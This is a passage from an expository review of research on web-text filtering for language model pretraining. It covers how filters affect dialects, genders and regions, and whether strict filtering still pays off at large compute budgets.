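Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much broader group of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used programs to extract each site's subject, its country, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, and, for people, their occupations. They then took another page from each site at random and ran ten filters on it: five quality models, the Gopher rules and four language identifiers.

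For the quality models, the team looked at which pages fell in the lowest-scoring tenth and which in the highest. If a filter ignored occupation, every figure in this table would be 10%:

| Positive examples or method | Occupation with most pages in the bottom tenth | Occupation with most pages in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mix like GPT-3's | Home inspector (33%) | Correspondent (38%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspector (31%) | Game developer (43%) |
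| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilter (25%) | Correspondent (32%) |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planner (21%) | Laureate (35%) |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Jewellery designer (17%) | Law clerk (30%) |

The occupations whose pages score well largely match the subjects in the positive examples. Reddit users share a lot of news and software, but few link to a local home inspector's website. All five models also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

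Nearly every filter removed organizations' pages more often than individuals', even within the same subject. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The team had expected organizations to do better because they can pay for editing. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many of the organizations were shops listing products.

The differences between regions were mostly smaller than those between occupations. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, while the language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many Eastern Asian sites sell equipment, a subject that scores badly everywhere, but Asian pages still got the lowest English scores after the team adjusted for subject and length. Some of these pages were bilingual. On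 others, the identifiers misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language. The team found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

The study probably understates the problem for some kinds of English, because every page had already passed a fastText threshold of 0.5. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter alone, mostly at cut-offs chosen for comparison, so their figures don't measure how much a complete pipeline would remove.

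### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the dialect that the audit of C4 called African American English. They used the same tweet-based statistical model as that audit. The model labelled 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 as African American Language, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

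Three native speakers then read some of the labelled C4 documents and looked for features of the dialect:

| Probability given by the model | Documents in which speakers found the dialect |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

Most of the labels were wrong, and the error rate rose with the model's confidence. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

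This weakens the study's main test of filters. The test compared texts from RedPajama-v2 that the model had labelled as African American English, with a probability of at least 0.8, with an equal number that it had labelled as White Mainstream English. Of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, 13 gave the first group lower scores on average. But if the labels are as unreliable in RedPajama-v2 as in C4, more than two-thirds of that group don't contain the dialect, and some may be lists of search terms, which filters are meant to give low scores. The White Mainstream English texts were also about 50% longer, and longer texts scored higher in the school newspaper study.

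A second test included transcripts of real conversations, where the dialect is much more certain. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than African American tweets or hip-hop lyrics. That suggests a text's source strongly affects its score, but the test had no matching transcripts in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters penalize the dialect itself.

### Text about women and transgender people

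Filters can also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers remove harmful text. They found eight kinds of strategy, including blocklists, toxicity classifiers and human review, but few recent reports gave enough detail to reproduce the filtering.

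They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 pages. A program found the names of people in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers call people "post-colonial" if they come from formerly colonized countries or belong to certain minorities in Western ones. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed:

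| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier (Reddit links) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the opposite and removed much more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, so their share would be 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the classifier trained on Reddit links. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. These samples clearly show a change in that direction, but it is small, and the quality classifiers would more than offset it.

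The real effect is hard to judge from this test. The researchers removed only the sentence that contained a listed word, whereas C4 drops the whole page, so the list could have a larger effect in practice. But the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, so much of the gender gap may come from removing pornography, which is the list's purpose. The test also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

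#### Rates within flagged text

In a later study, Stranisci and colleagues included people whom a text describes without naming. They started with 72,659 sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Of these sentences, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. It had flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

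These percentages are based only on sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all the text about each group the word list removes. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each group, and at least one filter flags 200 of those about transgender people and 400 of those about cisgender people. At the study's rates, the word list would flag 154 and 194 of them, respectively. It would then remove a smaller share of the text about transgender people, even though 76.8% is the higher rate. In reality it may well remove a larger share, but the published rates aren't enough to tell.

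The other three pretraining filters didn't flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% of transgender mentions and 23.0% of cisgender mentions. The other systems that flagged transgender mentions more often, as the word list did, were guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The evidence that pretraining filters treat transgender people differently therefore comes from a single word list.

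#### The figure for Central America

The word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, the highest rate for any region. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many such sentences there were, only that a region needed at least 50 to be included in the analysis. There must have been at least 400, because another filter flagged 0.2% of them, and one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more.

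The group is therefore not tiny, but the sentences may come from very few pages. Two of the guardrails also flagged over 95% of them, which would be easy to explain if many came from similar pornographic spam. The study's confidence intervals for these rates would then be too narrow, because they treat every sentence as independent. A count of pages and websites would show whether the figure applies to Central Americans in general.

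#### What the annotators judged

The two linguistics students who would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text read only 500 sentences. They made the same decision on 85% of them, but two people who keep most sentences will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.46, usually considered moderate. It implies that they would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance.

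The annotators also saw each sentence without the page it came from. One wanted to keep a line from an escort advertisement because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, while similar lines elsewhere were marked for removal. Someone who saw the full advertisement, or knew that a harmless sentence came from a pornographic page, might decide differently. The result is good evidence that the filters flag many inoffensive sentences, but it doesn't give an error rate for whole pages.

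### Why some of this text should go

Some of the text that filters remove would teach a model a distorted picture of the people the text is supposed to represent. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't appear to have a human author, and others included social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things.

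Even after filtering with C4's word list, the speakers considered 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the list, so the list did remove some of the text it should. The figure for stereotypes is very uncertain because the speakers' agreement on that question was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02).

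Speakers of a dialect may not want models trained on more of it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. A model can understand a dialect without writing in it, but it learns both abilities from the same training text, so a developer would have to separate them later. Adding text can also add private information. Lucy and colleagues point out that some website owners would rather keep their writing out of training data.

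Using a quality classifier instead of harm filters would leave most of the abuse in place. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those the harm filters had flagged.

### Whether the removals change a model

The most direct experiment is already five years old. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective API to remove documents from C4 above three toxicity thresholds, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version. The table shows how often a model wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts without a prompt, and its loss on other C4 documents:

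| Documents removed | Documents left | Toxic text in 25 attempts | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Toxicity above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Toxicity above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Toxicity above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The team then measured loss on tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model did much worse on the African American English tweets, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, which means it typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability it did in the White-aligned tweets. Filtering worsened predictions for both sets, but more so for the African American English tweets.

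Filtering also changed how well models predicted text about people. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened predictions for that group most.

A filter can widen an existing gap in how well a trained model handles different groups' writing, and create a new one. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern after making language models less toxic. The models became disproportionately worse at predicting African American English and text that mentioned minorities, and crowdworkers found that they also continued African American English less well than before.

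It is less clear why the gap widened in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues. Filtering worsened predictions of toxic text the most, and Perspective rates African American tweets as toxic more often. Some of those ratings are mistakes, but tweets with real profanity would also become harder to predict, whatever their dialect. Comparing only harmless tweets would separate the two explanations. The experiment also had no model trained on C4 with the same number of documents removed at random.

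Its filters were much stricter than some that developers use, and even the mildest removed 15% of documents. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed only about 0.1% of the mentions in the samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier studied, so filtering at that threshold would probably affect a model much less. The strict filter also had benefits for both groups. When human raters judged what the models wrote after tweets in each dialect, they found less toxicity than without filtering and no clear difference between the dialects.

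#### Comparisons between whole corpora

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. They kept the tokenizer and other settings the same, and their tests included tweets in both dialects. But the corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, and either could explain why one model handles a dialect better than another. C4 is all web text, for example, while The Pile also has books and scientific papers.

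One of their results shows how badly a model can predict text that its training corpus leaves out. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers in LaTeX, while values for ordinary text are usually in the tens or low hundreds. C4's rules drop pages with curly brackets, which LaTeX uses constantly, so the model would have seen almost no LaTeX. No corpus in these studies excludes a dialect of English as completely as C4 excludes LaTeX.

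*Dolma* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the filters because it compares versions of a single web pipeline and includes the same collection of tweets among its tests. Developers could easily report a separate result for each dialect in their usual evaluations.

There is even less evidence on regional knowledge and stereotypes. Sabolčec and colleagues found that quality classifiers made no clear difference to a model's score on questions about different regions, but they didn't test harm filters. No published experiment seems to have compared stereotypes in models trained with and without C4's word list.

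### An experiment on C4's word list

The materials for that comparison already exist, since the auditors of C4 published the corpus both with and without the list. Researchers could train several models on each version and on two more:

- The corpus without the list, minus a random set of pages that matches the removed ones in number, length and subject. This would show whether a change comes from the list's choices or simply from having less text of that kind.
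- The corpus with the list, plus the removed pages that members of the affected groups consider harmless. If the list's mistakes cause a gap, restoring these pages should narrow it.

The dialect tests could use transcripts of everyday conversation and ask the same comprehension questions in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The stereotype tests could use questions that give no basis for choosing between two people, as the C4 audit did. Questions about places and local customs would test regional knowledge. The team should repeat all the tests after training the models to hold conversations, because that training could hide a difference or make it worse.

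The word list's effect on dialect might be too small to detect. By the labels Deas and colleagues used, the list reduced African American Language from about one document in 900 to one in 1,300, though fewer than half of those labels are correct. If the labeled documents are of average length, a training set of 28 billion tokens would contain about 22 million tokens of the dialect instead of 32 million. Both amounts are tiny, so adding good conversational text might help a model with the dialect more than changing the list would.

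## Whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful

Most experiments with quality classifiers end before the model runs out of filtered text. A training run of 15 trillion tokens, like the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, would go through DCLM-Baseline's roughly 1 trillion unique tokens about 15 times. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only about 200 billion unique tokens, which the same run would go through about 75 times. A looser filter would keep more text, so training would repeat it less, but more of it would be poor.

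### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repetition costs. Their main measure was loss on held-out text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further repetition helped less and less. The team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

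equivalent fresh tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For a corpus of 1 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes through the corpus | Tokens read | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 15 | 15 trillion | 10.1 trillion |
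| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |

However long the training lasts, the last column never goes above 16 trillion.

In the formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. But Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that in about a quarter of the cases they could check, a model trained on the same text repeatedly ended up worse than one trained on it once. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in short training runs, and after about ten in long ones.

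Larger models benefit from fewer passes over a fixed corpus. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Mixing in other text allows more repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small collection could be repeated 15 to 20 times when the rest of the training text was fresh.

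### Why the best threshold depends on compute

The argument for adjusting filters to the compute budget began with models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested a popular filter that keeps 10% of a set of 128 million image-caption pairs. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. After about 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pairs gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the unfiltered set.

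Larger training runs can favor a looser filter even when no text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, kept different shares, and trained models without repeating any text. The best share to keep was about 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the team estimated that it would be 30% for one of 10²³. The best share rose much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, which suggests that larger models learn more from lower-ranked text.

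Sedova and colleagues tested different filtering thresholds when the filtered text is repeated. They mixed a small amount of high-scoring DCLM text with ordinary DCLM text and measured loss on the examples used to train the DCLM classifier. The top 5% of documents worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% after that. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which was repeated far more often.

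#### Evidence for keeping a strict filter

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that strict filtering can still help when the filtered text is repeated many times. Training for ten passes on DCLM-Baseline text gave better benchmark scores than training for one pass on RefinedWeb text, which has ten times as many documents because it skips the quality classifier.

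This worked only after the team increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorization. Doubling weight decay raised a 12.6-billion-parameter model's CORE score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3. A single pass through fresh DCLM-Baseline text still did better, scoring 55.0.

Fang and colleagues tested at most ten passes in this comparison. They expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, because repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times could then work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

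They also tried repeating documents according to their quality. Training on each selected document about three times gave a CORE score of 40.4. Allowing up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others gave 41.2. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the method can use mediocre pages while giving them less weight than good ones.

### How Nemotron-CC keeps more text

Su and colleagues designed Nemotron-CC for training runs of about 15 trillion tokens. They scored every document with three classifiers and kept the highest score, so a page could rank well if only one classifier rated it highly. They then divided the documents into 20 groups and tested each group's usefulness by continuing to train a partly trained model on it. They used the results to define five quality levels, and they kept even the lowest level, about 400 billion tokens, in the corpus.

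The team also used a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite some of the text. The model rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It turned the best pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts, which produced 1.5 trillion tokens restating those pages' information.

In 1-trillion-token training runs, a model trained on the full corpus averaged 57.8 on ten benchmarks, about the same as one trained on DCLM-Baseline (57.0). A model trained on a 1.1-trillion-token selection of the best real and synthetic text averaged 60.1, so strict selection still gave better results when training was short.

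The Nemotron-CC team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, five points above Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but its average over the ten benchmarks was only half a point higher. The two models differ in much more than their web text. Training a second model for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM-Baseline would have tested the value of more unique text directly, but the team reports no such run.

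### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when a developer has so much compute that only the supply of text matters. For each corpus, they varied the model size and training length and recorded the lowest loss they could reach, regardless of how much compute it took.

They started with their sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and five filtered versions of it. Three versions each used a single rule, one used all the RefinedWeb rules, and one used the whole DCLM-Baseline recipe. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of texts written by a language model) and averaged the three.

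With a model of 15 million parameters, unfiltered text never performed as well as the first four filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, it outperformed all five after enough training, and it did so earlier in larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37. At small compute budgets, unfiltered text was the worst choice.

The tests used clean English text from C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Most of the pool's tokens fail the English filter, but models still predicted that text better after training on them.

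The DCLM-Baseline version had only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with 1 billion parameters, so the team tried again with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, slightly more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Sufficiently large models still did better on the unfiltered pool. Results on three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

#### Adding junk on purpose

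Mohri and colleagues then made the pool worse. In one test, they added documents made of random strings such as "htb hqovl bwdws". In another, they added more crawled pages with their words shuffled, up to eight times as much text as the pool.

Both kinds of junk harmed the smallest model. Larger models did almost as well with random strings as with the original pool, and they benefited from shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest beat the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens. A model can still learn from a shuffled page about France that "Paris" and "France" occur together.

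Training on the shuffled pages did make a model worse at predicting the first word of a document, because it had no context yet to show whether the text was shuffled. After a few words it did, and its average loss was lower. This fits the idea that a large model learns to recognize junk and treats it separately.

#### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the full DCLM pool of 240 trillion. To see how the result changes with scale, the team compared unfiltered text with the RefinedWeb version for pools of up to 10 billion tokens. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with a model of 80 million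 parameters the unfiltered text never overtook the filtered version on the largest pool.

The team extended these trends in two ways, using the standard estimate of training compute:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One projection assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumes four passes through the pool. In both, the full pool beats its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ operations. The paper estimates that current frontier pretraining uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

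The two projections use the same measured crossing points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also imply very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool, while training for four passes implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the team tested, so the figure is a rough guess at best.

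The Apple study shows how much such estimates depend on the starting text. Its formula for the best share of text to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than current frontier training is estimated to use. But the starting text was Nemotron-CC, which Su and colleagues had already cleaned, so the result applies to dropping the last quality filter, not every filter. The Apple team also warns that the formula may fail as the share approaches 100%.

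#### Why larger models tolerate poor text

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose a program has to learn several patterns that link inputs to outputs, and its inputs show clearly which pattern applies. The program's rank, r, limits how many patterns it can store. If the patterns have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is:

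error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

A pattern is stronger if it is more common in the data. Suppose two useful patterns have squared strengths of 9 and 4, and a junk pattern has a squared strength of 6. A program of rank 2 can store only two patterns. It gets the lowest overall error by storing the 9 and the 6, so it loses the weaker useful pattern. Filtering out the junk would make room for that pattern. A program of rank 3 can store all three, so the filter no longer helps.

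This explains why junk might not harm a large model, but not why the rejected text lowers its loss. The mathematics assumes unlimited data, but data was scarce in the experiments. The benefit presumably comes from useful information in the rejected pages, and perhaps also from their added variety, which makes memorization harder.

### What the experiments leave open

"Unfiltered" in this study means text that resiliparse had already extracted, with most of the menus, scripts and styling code removed. The result therefore doesn't support training on raw HTML.

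The closest independent check supports only part of the conclusion. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also used the DCLM pool and found that training once on unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text. However, the paper suggests that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. No one seems to have published a direct replication of Mohri and colleagues' experiments.

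*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Repetition hurt these models more than ordinary ones, and they began to fall behind at 16 to 32 repetitions. Mohri and colleagues trained only ordinary models. With mixture-of-experts models, heavy repetition would hurt a strictly filtered corpus most, but their projection with 42 passes would also be in doubt.

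Duplicates could be a bigger problem in the full crawl than in a small sample. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many crawl files, the share of near copies rose from 33% to 83%. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain few duplicates, though they don't expect this to change their general conclusion. It still might, since Muennighoff and colleagues cite a study in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse.

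The pool also predates 2023, so it contains little of the AI-generated text common in newer crawls. Fluent text with invented facts may be much harder for a model to ignore than random strings.

#### False statements

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more damage than junk. A model of any size that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini compare the pages with the correct answers. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1 in all four subjects. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

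This is encouraging for textbook facts, but few people publish false claims about the topics covered in astronomy exams. Medical rumours, political claims and stories about private individuals would be a harder test.

A filter improves accuracy only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the pages on a question are correct. If a filter keeps half of the correct pages and a quarter of the wrong ones, the correct share rises to about 95%. If it keeps the same share of both, the correct share stays at 90% and the model has less text to learn from. Many quality filters may be closer to the second case. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter scored unreliable news sites about as high as reliable ones.

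#### Bias and behaviour

The main measure was loss on three collections of fairly clean text. It can't show whether a model trained on the whole crawl is more biased, writes more abuse or reveals more personal data. It also can't show whether to remove dangerous technical knowledge, since such a filter is meant to make a model worse at one subject. A developer could drop the quality classifier and keep the filters for harmful content.

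### Useful text in low-scoring pages

A developer can keep the top-scoring pages and use other criteria to find useful text among the rejected ones. Running several extractors recovers some pages that a single one would lose. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) instead looked for useful pages that a quality score had ranked too low.

The Amazon team divided a private web corpus into 200 groups by quality score. Production pipelines mainly use the top group. The researchers had a language model label 14 million pages by properties such as reasoning depth, educational level and timeliness (how long the information stays useful). They trained smaller models to label the rest, then tested filters based on one or more of these properties.

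Models were compared by their loss on the answers to benchmark questions. In the nine groups just below the top, the best filter improved results over unfiltered text from the same groups by 12.1% on reasoning, 9.5% on coding and 2.0% on knowledge. The pages it selected also beat the unfiltered top group by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. Many pipelines discard pages from further down, but after filtering, these pages also beat the top group on coding.

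These results suggest that rejected pages contain a lot of useful text, but they don't support removing all filters. The training runs used at most 56.6 billion tokens, and at that scale selecting pages worked better than keeping every page in a group.

The new filters also favor some kinds of content over others. Keeping only pages that apply equally in every culture improved reasoning and coding but slightly worsened results on MMLU, which includes questions on law and history. Keeping only pages whose information never goes out of date was one of the most effective single filters. This filter would remove most news, but none of the benchmarks tested knowledge of recent events.
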